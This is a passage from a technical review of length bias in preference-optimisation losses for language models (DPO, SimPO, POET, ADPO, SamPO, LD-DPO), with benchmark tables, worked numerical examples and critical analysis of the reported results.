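| Mistral-Base | DPO | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1,569 | 11.2 |
| | DPO + POET | 24.7 | 17.7 | 1,401 | 14.6 |
| | SimPO | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,777 | 16.0 |
| | SimPO + POET | 24.2 | 23.7 | 1,939 | 17.4 |
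| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 16.9 | 14.4 | 1,644 | 18.6 |
| | DPO + POET | 28.4 | 21.4 | 1,403 | 25.5 |
| | SimPO | 28.0 | 25.3 | 1,777 | 13.5 |
| | SimPO + POET | 33.8 | 32.3 | 1,964 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | DPO | 65.9 | 63.3 | 1,998 | 36.3 |
| | DPO + POET | 70.4 | 58.2 | 1,615 | 29.1 |
| | SimPO | 68.1 | 62.4 | 1,805 | 29.9 |
| | SimPO + POET | 70.1 | 57.9 | 1,609 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | DPO | 78.4 | 76.1 | 2,026 | 61.2 |
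| | DPO + POET | 79.7 | 72.2 | 1,756 | 61.7 |
| | SimPO | 78.5 | 73.7 | 1,854 | 58.6 |
| | SimPO + POET | 80.1 | 74.5 | 1,860 | 61.6 |

The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was 11.8 points, for DPO on Mistral-Base. Xiao and colleagues give the same figure in the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, but an earlier version of the paper reported 15.6 points for this setup. The two chat models gained much less, between 1.3 and 4.5 points.

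With DPO, POET shortened all four models' answers. With SimPO, it made the base models' answers about 10% longer, and both win rates still rose. Shorter answers therefore can't fully explain POET's gains.

With DPO, Llama-3-Instruct's length-controlled rate rose by 4.5 points, but its raw rate fell by 5.1 and its answers became 19% shorter. Xiao and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to the judge's preference for long answers. The Arena-Hard score, which also isn't corrected for length, fell by 7.2 points. The judge may have marked the answers down only for being shorter, or the answers may have left out something that Arena-Hard's technical questions required. Gemma's answers became 13% shorter with DPO but its Arena-Hard score held steady, so shorter answers don't always lower the score.

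Xiao and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 as the judge on both tests instead of the standard GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores are not comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's. DeepSeek V3 cost about a thirty-sixth as much and agreed with human annotators slightly more often, 67.3% of the time against 65.7%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether POET improves the openings of answers, as its motivation implies it should. They took 500 new prompts, sampled five answers to each from models trained with and without POET, and cut the answers to prefixes of various lengths. They then had the model from before preference training complete every prefix three times, so that any difference in the results had to come from the prefixes. ArmoRM scored the completions of POET's prefixes higher at every length.

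POET also raised a safety score from 45.2% to 82.1%. The method suits safety training because the first few words of a response usually show whether the model will refuse or comply with a harmful request. The opening can mislead, though, since a model may begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data gives "shallow alignment", which improves test scores but may move the model further from what people want.

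### Equal length or just less text

POET both makes the responses equally long and removes late text from the training data. SamPO, the down-sampling method of Lu and colleagues, also compares equal numbers of tokens, but picks those from the longer response at random. D2PO gives later tokens less weight but leaves the number of tokens unequal. Xiao and colleagues compared all three methods in combination with DPO on Mistral-Base.

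| Method | Equal token counts | Favours early tokens | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | 12.9 |
| D2PO | no | yes | 15.1 |
| SamPO | yes | no | 22.4 |
| POET | yes | yes | 24.7 |

SamPO, which does not favour the opening of a response, gains 9.5 points over DPO, compared with 11.8 for POET and only 2.2 for D2PO. Most of the benefit in this comparison therefore seems to come from equal token counts. This result fits poorly with the prefix explanation, which predicts that D2PO should do well. However, the comparison covers one model, and D2PO's result may depend on how quickly its weights decline.

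Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on Skywork data in which the responses had been shortened but still differed in length, and used GPT-4o to judge the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers. Cutting the example pair to half length would leave two chosen tokens and three rejected ones, the same ratio as before.

| Share of each response kept | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
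| No preference training | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| 50% | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| 40% | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| 33% | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| 25% | 21.1 | 21.0 |

Removing half of the text made almost no difference, but removing three quarters eliminated the entire benefit of training. These results support POET's premise that much of the preference signal comes early, but suggest that shortening alone doesn't produce gains like POET's. The evidence is indirect because the model, data and judge all differ from those of Xiao and colleagues, and DPO improved results by only 3.4 points even with the full text.

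The main evidence against discarding the whole tail comes from a method that keeps part of it. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced LD-DPO, which multiplies the log-probabilities beyond the shared length by a constant α between 0 and 1. The score of a response becomes

$$s_\alpha(y)=\beta\sum_{i\le n}\ell_i+\alpha\,\beta\sum_{i>n}\ell_i.$$

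Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 gives the same loss as POET with DPO. In the example, an α of 0.5 gives the rejected response a score of −0.85 and the pair a margin of 1.65, halfway between the margins under those two methods.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.2% with DPO to 44.0% at α = 0.5, then fell at lower values. The answers became much shorter as α went from 1 to 0.5, but hardly any shorter below that. Liu and colleagues conclude that halving the weight of the extra tokens is enough to remove the bias towards long answers, and that discarding those tokens also discards real preferences. The best α was 0.3 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for that of Qwen2 7B, and about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the base versions.

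These results don't contradict POET's gains over DPO, because full truncation may well do better than DPO and still do worse than partial truncation. The lower optimal α for base models also fits POET's results, where base models gained most. However, Liu and colleagues list no α below 0.1, so they may have argued against α = 0 from the trend, without training a model at that setting. They also used a β of 0.1 with DPO, while Xiao and colleagues used 0.01, and a direct comparison would need the same β for both methods.

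Liu and colleagues also varied which response they applied α to. Reducing the weight of extra tokens gave 43.4% when applied only to chosen responses, 42.2% when applied only to rejected responses, and 44.0% when applied to both. Extra tokens in either response therefore contribute to the problem, which supports POET's choice to cut whichever response is longer.

### A dataset on which POET did worse

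POET lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points when Xiao and colleagues applied it to SimPO on the v0.1 dataset. They compared this result with those from two other sets of responses for Llama 3 8B. The third set in the table is more varied because two of the three models that generated it were blends of Llama 3's base and instruct versions.

| Dataset | Order preserved (%) | Average score gap (× 100) | Change in LC win rate (points) |
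|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1 | 93.8 | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| v0.2 | 98.5 | 2.3 | +2.0 |
| Blended models | 98.9 | 2.9 | +2.9 |

The score gap is the average difference between ArmoRM's scores for the full chosen and rejected responses. The gap is small in v0.1, so losing a modest amount of text can more easily reverse the order of the two responses. Xiao and colleagues advise users to check whether truncation preserves the order in their own data before adopting POET. They suggest using the score gap as an indicator that takes less compute, since it requires no completions.

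Neither number gives a clear threshold. In the UltraFeedback test, truncation preserved the order in only 91.4% of cases, a lower share than for v0.1, yet SimPO with POET gained 4.2 points on Mistral-Base. The 91.4% may be too low because the responses were unfamiliar to Zephyr. Three datasets are also too few to separate the effect of reversed pairs from that of generally weak labels, which would harm training with or without truncation.

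### Errors after the cut

Xiao and colleagues say that their method, POET, is limited on tasks such as mathematics, where the end of a response determines whether it is correct. Suppose the prompt asks for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount. The chosen response is "25% of 40 is 10, so 30" and the rejected one is "A quarter of 40 is 10, and 40 minus 10 is 20". If each word, number, comma and EOS counts as one token, the chosen response has 9 tokens and the rejected one 14. POET cuts the rejected response to "A quarter of 40 is 10, and 40", which removes its only error.

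Truncation removes the only error, the final "20", from the training data. DPO would lower the probability of both the correct steps and the wrong answer, whereas POET lowers the probability of only correct steps. A competent model would probably complete the truncated response with "minus 10 is 30", so the two responses should count as equally good, but the label still marks one as better.

The effect is starker if the responses begin with the same words. Suppose the question is "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", the chosen response is "Au" and the rejected one is "Au, from the Greek aurum". The only mistake is "Greek", since aurum is Latin. After truncation, the loss compares "Au" and EOS with "Au" and a comma. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured data, shows that the gradients of tokens before the first difference cancel exactly in DPO. The pair therefore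 trains the model to stop after "Au" and teaches it nothing about the word's origin.

Some response pairs in real preference data differ only late in the text. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes predicting human preferences from a network's internal activity. With a limit of 384 tokens, 615 of 8,000 test pairs became identical because their responses differed only after the limit. The scoring program counted every identical pair as an error, which lowered the measured accuracy from 61.5% to 56.5%. POET can't make two responses identical as long as the shorter one ends with EOS, because the longer one has a different token at that position. But as the example with gold shows, that one difference may have nothing to do with the reason for the label.

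POET's training data were general instructions, so its GSM8K results show how truncating a general dataset affects mathematical skill, but not what happens when the truncated responses are themselves solutions. With DPO, POET lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 51.1% for Llama-3-Base and from 77.4% to 75.4% for Llama-3-Instruct, but raised it from 41.9% to 45.0% for Gemma. With SimPO, it raised accuracy for all three models.

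Xiao and colleagues play down the limit, arguing that developers rarely use this kind of training for mathematics. Counterexamples include ADPO, which Oi and colleagues trained on mathematical problems, and Step-DPO, a 2024 method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe. Step-DPO finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution and compares it with a correct step that continues from the same point. Because the training pair begins where the solutions separate, truncating it to equal length would be less likely to remove the error than truncating a pair of complete solutions.

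## Dividing both responses into the same number of parts

POET makes two responses equally long by discarding text. The second family of ADPO losses, which Oi and colleagues call the adaptive family, does not remove or add tokens. It divides both responses into the same number of parts and compares them part by part, so the parts of the longer response contain more tokens.

### The floor formula

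The developer chooses one number of parts, $m$, for the whole dataset. In a response of $T$ tokens, the number of tokens in part $i$ is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{iT}{m}\right\rfloor-\left\lfloor\frac{(i-1)T}{m}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The part sizes add up to $T$, and no two of them differ by more than one. As in the static family, $S(i)$ is the sum of the log-ratios in part $i$, and the loss has one term per part:

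$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta S^{w}(i)-\beta S^{l}(i)\bigr).$$

With $m=1$, each response is a single part and the loss is the same as DPO's. With $m=2$, the chosen response in the example pair has two parts of two tokens each, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The rejected response has two parts of three tokens each, with scores of −0.4 and −0.7. The margins are 1.0 and 0.9, and with β at 1 the loss is 0.313 + 0.341, or about 0.654.

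| m | Chosen part sizes | Rejected part sizes | Margins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.97 |

The margins add up to 1.9 in every row because each real token counts once. By coincidence, $m=3$ gives the same three margins as the static family with windows of two tokens, in a different order. One of the static margins came from comparing two rejected tokens with padding, whereas here every comparison has real tokens on both sides.

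The last part always contains the EOS tokens of both responses, so both fall in the same comparison. Every pair has $m$ terms regardless of length, so at the start of training a pair of 50-token responses and a pair of 500-token responses both have a loss of $m$ log 2, which is about 177 for $m=256$. The static loss, by contrast, starts higher for longer pairs.

### What relative position matches

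Proportional division compares text at the same relative position, such as the last third of one response with the last third of the other. This works well if the longer response makes the same points at greater length throughout, but less well if its extra text is all in one place.

Suppose the question is how many legs three spiders have. The chosen answer is "Three times eight is 24", which has six tokens if each word, number and EOS counts as one. The table divides this answer and two rambling twelve-token rejected answers into three parts each.

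| Part | Chosen | Rejected, preamble first | Rejected, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three times | Well you see we | Three times eight is |
| 2 | eight is | need three times eight | 26 and that is |
| 3 | 24 (EOS) | which is 26 (EOS) | my final answer (EOS) |

If the rambling comes first, the right and wrong numbers both fall in part 3, so they are compared with each other. Pairing by absolute position would match "24" with "need" and leave "26" without a counterpart. If the rambling comes last, absolute position works better because it pairs the four shared opening words with themselves and "24" with "26", whereas proportional division compares "24" with "my final answer".

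In the answer-first pair, the division also gives shared words different weights in the two responses. "Eight is" falls in part 2 of the chosen response and part 1 of the rejected one. Under DPO and the token-level static loss, the gradients on such shared opening words cancel. With three parts, they no longer cancel, because the upward push has the weight of part 2 and the downward push has the weight of part 1.

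The weights are equal when training starts but can become unequal. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratio of "26" to −1.5 and left all the others at zero. Part 2 then has a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.18, while part 1 has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.50. As a result, training lowers the probability of "eight is", even though the phrase is correct in both answers. If nothing else changed, the probability would stop falling once both margins reached 0.75, when the phrase would be about half as probable as under the reference model.

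Real reasoning data contain similar mismatches. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening chains of reasoning, includes a pair of solutions to an equation with exponents. The idea of rewriting both sides with the same base appears in the first sentence of the rejected solution but only in the third sentence of the chosen one, after "Alright" and "Hmm, okay". Matching by absolute or relative position does not reliably pair such equivalent steps.

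### More parts than tokens

Oi and colleagues' formal definition requires every part to have at least one token, which is possible only if $m$ is no larger than the number of tokens in the shorter response. The floor formula does not enforce this limit and produces empty parts when $m$ exceeds it.

With $m=6$, the rejected response in the example has one token per part, but the chosen response has part sizes of 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. If an empty part scores zero, the margins are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loss is 3.29. The rejected tokens at positions 1 and 4 now have no chosen token to be compared with, whereas with masked padding this was true of the last two. Whenever $m$ exceeds a response's token count, its first part is empty and its last part is not.

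The effect is larger in longer responses. If the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the formula divides them as follows.

| m | Parts with a token from each | Chosen token only | Rejected token only | Empty on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 74 | 46 | 76 | 60 |
| 512 | 40 | 80 | 110 | 282 |

With 256 parts, 122 of the 270 real tokens are paired with an empty part. Token-level padding would leave only 30 tokens without a real counterpart. Parts that are empty in both responses only add a constant to the loss.

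As $m$ grows further, the loss turns into separate terms for individual tokens. It raises the probability of each chosen token and lowers that of each rejected one, with a weight that depends only on that token's own log-ratio. In this pair, only 30 comparisons between chosen and rejected tokens would remain, at positions where the two responses have covered exactly the same fraction of their length. A word in a shared opening is usually compared with an empty part in both responses, and the upward and downward effects on its probability then balance when its log-ratio is zero. The loss therefore tends to keep such words at their reference probability, which seems harmless.

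Whether the experiments had empty parts depends on how long the training responses were. Oi and colleagues divided GSM8K solutions into up to 512 parts. They don't give the solutions' lengths, but they followed the training setup of Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*. That paper estimates that sampling 64 continuations after every token of an incorrect GSM8K solution takes 581,425 tokens per solution. If each continuation ends about where the original solution did, a solution of $L$ tokens needs roughly $32L^2$ tokens of sampling, so $L$ is about 135.

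The lengths of the trained models' answers are another clue, although Oi and colleagues don't give a unit. After DPO, the four models' average lengths on GSM8K were between 258 and 391. If the unit is characters, these are close to the average of 293 that *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gives for GSM8K's reference answers. If it is tokens, the models wrote more than the 205 and 190 tokens that *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when asked to reason step by step.

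Other measurements are less clear. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeekMath 7B averaged 179 tokens on GSM8K and Qwen2.5 3B averaged 298. Qwen2.5's average almost matches the 300 for Qwen3 8B in the ADPO experiments, but the models are different. Characters still seem the more likely unit for the 300, because DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5 answered after seeing eight worked examples, which encourages short solutions.

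Settings of 256 and 512 therefore probably created more parts than a typical training response has tokens, and a setting of 128 put roughly one token in each part. Even if the unit is tokens, 512 is above the DPO average for every model. The code is not public, so it is unclear how the program treated the empty parts.

### Scores on GSM8K and MATH500

Oi and colleagues trained four models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K's training problems. They made three passes through the data with β set to 1, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K's test problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on GSM8K and then on MATH500.

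| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (m = 1) | 64.37 / 18.0 | 77.03 / 39.8 | 86.96 / 53.8 | 67.78 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 35.9 |
| Static, k = 8 | 64.97 / 18.2 | 76.88 / 40.0 | 87.79 / 54.2 | 68.39 / 32.0 | 74.5 / 36.1 |
| Static, k = 4 | 66.26 / 17.4 | 77.41 / 40.8 | 88.48 / 54.2 | 68.23 / 32.0 | 75.1 / 36.1 |
| Static, k = 2 | 66.57 / 18.6 | 77.63 / 41.2 | 88.25 / 54.2 | 70.05 / 33.6 | 75.6 / 36.9 |
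| Static, k = 1 | 66.41 / 18.0 | 78.09 / 39.8 | 88.48 / 54.4 | 70.36 / 34.8 | 75.8 / 36.8 |
| Adaptive, m = 2 | 64.29 / 19.6 | 76.88 / 40.2 | 87.95 / 53.8 | 68.61 / 33.4 | 74.4 / 36.8 |
| Adaptive, m = 128 | 66.72 / 18.2 | 77.63 / 41.0 | 89.16 / 54.6 | 69.83 / 33.6 | 75.8 / 36.9 |
| Adaptive, m = 256 | 68.08 / 21.0 | 78.32 / 41.2 | 88.10 / 55.4 | 69.98 / 33.4 | 76.1 / 37.8 |
| Adaptive, m = 512 | 67.32 / 19.0 | 77.94 / 40.0 | 88.02 / 54.0 | 70.36 / 34.4 | 75.9 / 36.9 |

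With 256 parts, the main setting, ADPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3.0 on MATH500. It also beat DPO every time with 128 and 512 parts, but did less well with small numbers of parts. With 2 parts, ADPO scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K for Llama and Gemma. With 16 parts, it scored 52.4 on MATH500 for Qwen3, 1.4 points below DPO.

Oi and colleagues write that static windows of four tokens or fewer consistently outperform DPO. This holds for GSM8K but not for MATH500, where Llama did worse with $k=4$ than it did with DPO, and no better with $k=1$.

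Over three training runs, the standard deviations for DPO and for ADPO with 256 parts were at most 0.29 points on GSM8K and 0.73 on MATH500. These figures don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test problems. An accuracy of 68% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the standard error for MATH500 scores is about two points. Comparing methods on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty. A one-point gain for a single model is still weak evidence, but the gains for all four models together are fairly convincing.

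ADPO also scored higher than DPO on GSM8K for all four models at β values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. For Llama, the gap shrank from 6.1 points at β = 0.5 to 1.0 point at β = 1.5. When each method uses its best β, ADPO leads by 4.2 points on Llama, 2.3 on DeepSeekMath, 1.1 on Gemma and 0.8 on Qwen3.

ADPO also led with smaller and larger LoRA weights, and on Llama 3 70B, where it scored 89.23 against 88.10. With all of Llama 3 8B's weights trained, ADPO scored 67.32 on GSM8K and 20.0 on MATH500. The DPO scores listed for that comparison, 64.37 and 18.0, are the same as those with LoRA, so they may not come from a separate run.

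Oi and colleagues combined the division with cDPO, a method from Lin and colleagues. cDPO trains one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and uses the difference in their predictions to find "critical tokens" that make a solution go wrong. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. cDPO then gives these tokens more weight in the rejected response. Dividing the responses into 256 parts raised cDPO's scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 to 3.4 points on MATH500.

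Like padding, dividing the responses adds little computing time. Training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K took 2,202 seconds with ordinary DPO and between 2,226 and 2,327 seconds with two or more parts. Part of the added time is not due to the extra comparisons, because DPO run through the ADPO program ($m=1$) took 2,234 seconds.

The effect on answer length varied. The averages below have the same unstated unit as before, probably characters.

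| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 317.8 | 342.8 | 869.7 | 917.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 391.2 | 518.5 | 895.2 | 2,192.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 299.7 | 294.9 | 513.8 | 525.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 257.7 | 280.8 | 682.6 | 662.9 |

Oi and colleagues describe ADPO's answers as slightly longer. That is fair for most of the table, but Gemma's MATH500 answers became almost two and a half times as long. They suggest that comparing every prefix encourages a model to write out its intermediate steps. With cDPO, the division shortened answers in seven of eight cases, and the length of Llama's MATH500 answers fell from 1,859.7 to 847.0.

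### Results on AlpacaEval 2

For conversation, Oi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a model that ranks responses, chose the preferred ones.

| Method | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| DPO (m = 1) | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| Static, k = 4 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Static, k = 2 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
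| Static, k = 1 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| Adaptive, m = 2 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Adaptive, m = 16 | 44.1 | 40.2 |
| Adaptive, m = 128 | 45.8 | 41.1 |
| Adaptive, m = 256 | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| Adaptive, m = 512 | 44.7 | 40.3 |

The length-controlled rates have standard errors of about 0.8 points, so the gain over DPO is clear for every setting except $m=2$. The differences among the finer settings are too small to rank them. The main comparison with SimPO uses the scores for 128 parts. ADPO and SimPO score almost the same with 256 parts, which is the main setting for mathematics.

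On Arena-Hard, ADPO scored 34.4%, DPO 32.6% and SimPO 33.8%, with standard errors of 1.4 points. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, ADPO scored 7.1 and both DPO and SimPO scored 7.0.

### Whether avoiding padding explains the scores

Oi and colleagues say the adaptive family performs better because it doesn't need padding. When the best setting from each family is compared, the adaptive family leads in five of the eight mathematics comparisons, ties in two and trails in one. Its clearest lead is with Llama on GSM8K, where it scores 68.08 against 66.57, a difference of 20 problems. It trails by two problems with DeepSeekMath on MATH500, where it scores 34.4 against 34.8. On AlpacaEval 2, both families have a best length-controlled win rate of 45.8.

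Picking the best score also favours the adaptive family slightly, because it had five settings besides DPO and the static family had four. The averages suggest a smaller difference. On GSM8K, 128 parts and single-token windows both average 75.8. Using 256 parts raises the average to 76.1, but most of the gain over DPO's 74.0 already appears with padding.

The two families also differ in more than padding. Changing from $k=1$ to $m=256$ changes the number of comparisons, which tokens the loss compares, and how much long pairs count relative to short ones. A cleaner test would keep the number of comparisons the same with and without padding by setting $m$ for each pair to the number of windows the static version would create. With eight-token windows, for example, responses of 400 and 100 tokens would each be divided into 50 parts, with eight tokens per part in the longer response and two in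 the shorter.

Empty parts are another problem for the explanation. If the program kept them, the best-scoring setting probably paired more real tokens with zeros than the token-level static loss did. The program could have avoided empty parts by capping $m$ at the length of the shorter response, but this is unlikely. With a cap, 256 and 512 parts would have given the same loss for most GSM8K pairs, yet Llama's scores for these settings differ by 0.76 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH500, several times the variation between runs.

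Scores remain stable at 512 parts, which suggests that matching positions exactly matters little. Most of the gain may come from weighting small pieces of text separately. ADPO may also help by making the chosen response more likely. Lin and colleagues found that DPO on GSM8K lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect solutions. Oi and colleagues found that ADPO raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, and that finer division strengthened both effects. When a chosen token is paired with an empty part, for example, the loss can fall only if that token becomes more likely.

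RPO adds a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and it gets results similar to ADPO's without dividing the responses into matching parts. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, RPO scored 67.5 on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B and 68.9 with DeepSeekMath, close to ADPO's 68.08 and 69.98. On MATH500, RPO scored 18.4 with Llama and 34.8 with DeepSeekMath, against ADPO's 21.0 and 33.4. These scores don't show which method is better, because the two sets come from different research groups and DPO scored about 59.6 with Llama in the earlier experiments.

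### Where the margins fall

Oi and colleagues tracked the margins and the variance of the rewards during training on mathematics. By the end, the margins were concentrated in the last few steps, and the variance had become small everywhere.

A concentration of quality differences late in the response suits proportional division when solutions end with the answer, because the last parts then compare the two answers. Xiao and colleagues found, by contrast, that quality differences in responses to general instructions appear early. The two results are compatible, since an arithmetic error can come at any point, while the opening of a general answer often sets its approach. Among 100 incorrect GSM8K solutions that Lin and colleagues examined, the critical token came before the error that human annotators had marked in 33 cases and after it in 32. So even in mathematics, no fixed relative position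 reliably contains the critical token.

### Dividing by reasoning step

Dividing a response into equal parts can split it in the middle of a sentence or step, and Oi and colleagues suspect that such arbitrary splits explain the weak results with few parts. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that its problems take between two and eight steps to solve. Dividing a solution at step boundaries would keep each calculation whole. But two solutions to the same problem can have different numbers of steps, so the responses could still be unequal in length, measured in steps instead of tokens.

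Most step-based methods avoid this by comparing two possible next steps after the same beginning, as Step-DPO does. The number of later steps doesn't matter because they don't enter the loss. The two steps can also differ in token length, because the loss sums the log-ratios within each step before comparing the two.

The methods differ in how they find the two steps:

- *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) explores a tree of partial solutions and prefers the next step with the higher estimated value.
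- *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge several candidate steps against one another and pairs the best with the worst. If the candidates tie, it discards them and goes back one step.
- *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (2025) cuts solutions where the model's confidence falls below a threshold, which need not be the end of a sentence. Its pairs share everything before an uncertain point.

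When the two responses share a beginning, both steps also continue the same text, which removes the difference in state that TBPO corrects with a weight. *GPO* (2025) proves a related result for pairs of continuations drawn from the reference model, where the label depends on which continuation has the greater advantage. The model that minimises this loss maximises the log-probability of each step, weighted by the exponential of its advantage divided by β.

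Ordinary preference datasets, however, don't contain such pairs. *Step-KTO* (2025) points out that Step-DPO needs extra processing to build them and repeated sampling to filter out incorrect intermediate steps. Step-KTO instead uses yes-or-no feedback on each step, so no step needs a counterpart in another solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) similarly scores every step of a solution, using a reward model. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes a similar method for agents, which looks for the critical steps in a failed attempt and tests alternatives by continuing from them.

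*HiPO* (2026) keeps complete responses but gives them the same structure. It uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite each response from a Stack Exchange dataset as a restated question, reasoning steps and a final answer. Every response then has three segments, and corresponding segments have the same purpose, which proportional division can't guarantee. The drawbacks are that the model trains on rewritten text and that the method relies on most responses fitting this form without much distortion.

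## Correcting for length without matching positions

DPO doesn't require each token in one response to have a counterpart in the other, but the longer response contributes more terms to the margin and gradient and can dominate both. Several methods correct for this while still making one comparison per pair.

### How the longer response dominates

When the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, DPO pushes four times as many token log-probabilities up as down, and swapping the labels reverses this ratio.

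The effect on the margin depends on whether training has raised or lowered the log-ratios. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. This is true if training has raised the log-ratios of both responses, but the reverse is true if it has lowered them. The table gives margins for β = 0.1 when the average log-ratio per token is 0.02 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

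| Average log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | 400 chosen tokens, 100 rejected | 100 chosen tokens, 400 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.01 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The second row may be more realistic, because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) try to correct this problem in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the DPO loss for 1,000 pairs against the length difference in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*. The loss was large where the chosen response was longer and small where it was shorter, which matches the second row. In that case, long chosen responses have more tokens in the gradient and a larger weight on each, so training favours wordy answers.

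Preference labels can also favour longer responses, which is a separate problem from length bias in the loss. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a preference dataset for Olmo 2. A model can learn from such labels to favour longer answers, even if the loss has no length bias. If the chosen response is longer in half the pairs, the labels don't favour length overall, but DPO's margin still depends on the lengths in each pair.

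Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, describe the corrections as different ways of choosing token weights in one formula:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\sum_{i}w_i\,\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\sum_{j}v_j\,\ell^{\,l}_j.$$

The table shows how much total weight each method gives to responses of 400 and 100 tokens in the same pair.

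| Method | Weight of a token | Total, 400 tokens | Total, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| SamPO | 1 if drawn, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Length averaging | 1 divided by the response's length | 1 | 1 |
| D2PO | 0.98 to the power of the number of earlier tokens | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| OTPO | higher if the other response has similar tokens | 100 | 100 |

### Drawing tokens at random

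SamPO (2024) predates POET and ADPO. It keeps every token of the shorter response and randomly samples the same number from the longer one. The model still processes both responses in full, and sampling only determines which tokens' log-ratios are summed.

In the example pair, SamPO keeps all four chosen tokens and draws four of the six rejected ones. The rejected tokens average −0.183, so the expected rejected sum is −0.73 and the expected margin is about 1.53. The actual margin lies between 1.2 and 1.9, depending on the draw.

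The margin can vary more with real responses. Im and colleagues found that after DPO training, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but many responses contained at least one token near −10. If SamPO draws 100 tokens from a 400-token response with one such token, it includes that token a quarter of the time. With β at 0.1, including it changes the margin by about 1.

To test for reliance on length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model that had already had supervised training, on each subset and on the full dataset. The table shows the average score of each resulting model on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Before preference training, Tulu 2 13B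 scored 49.69.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

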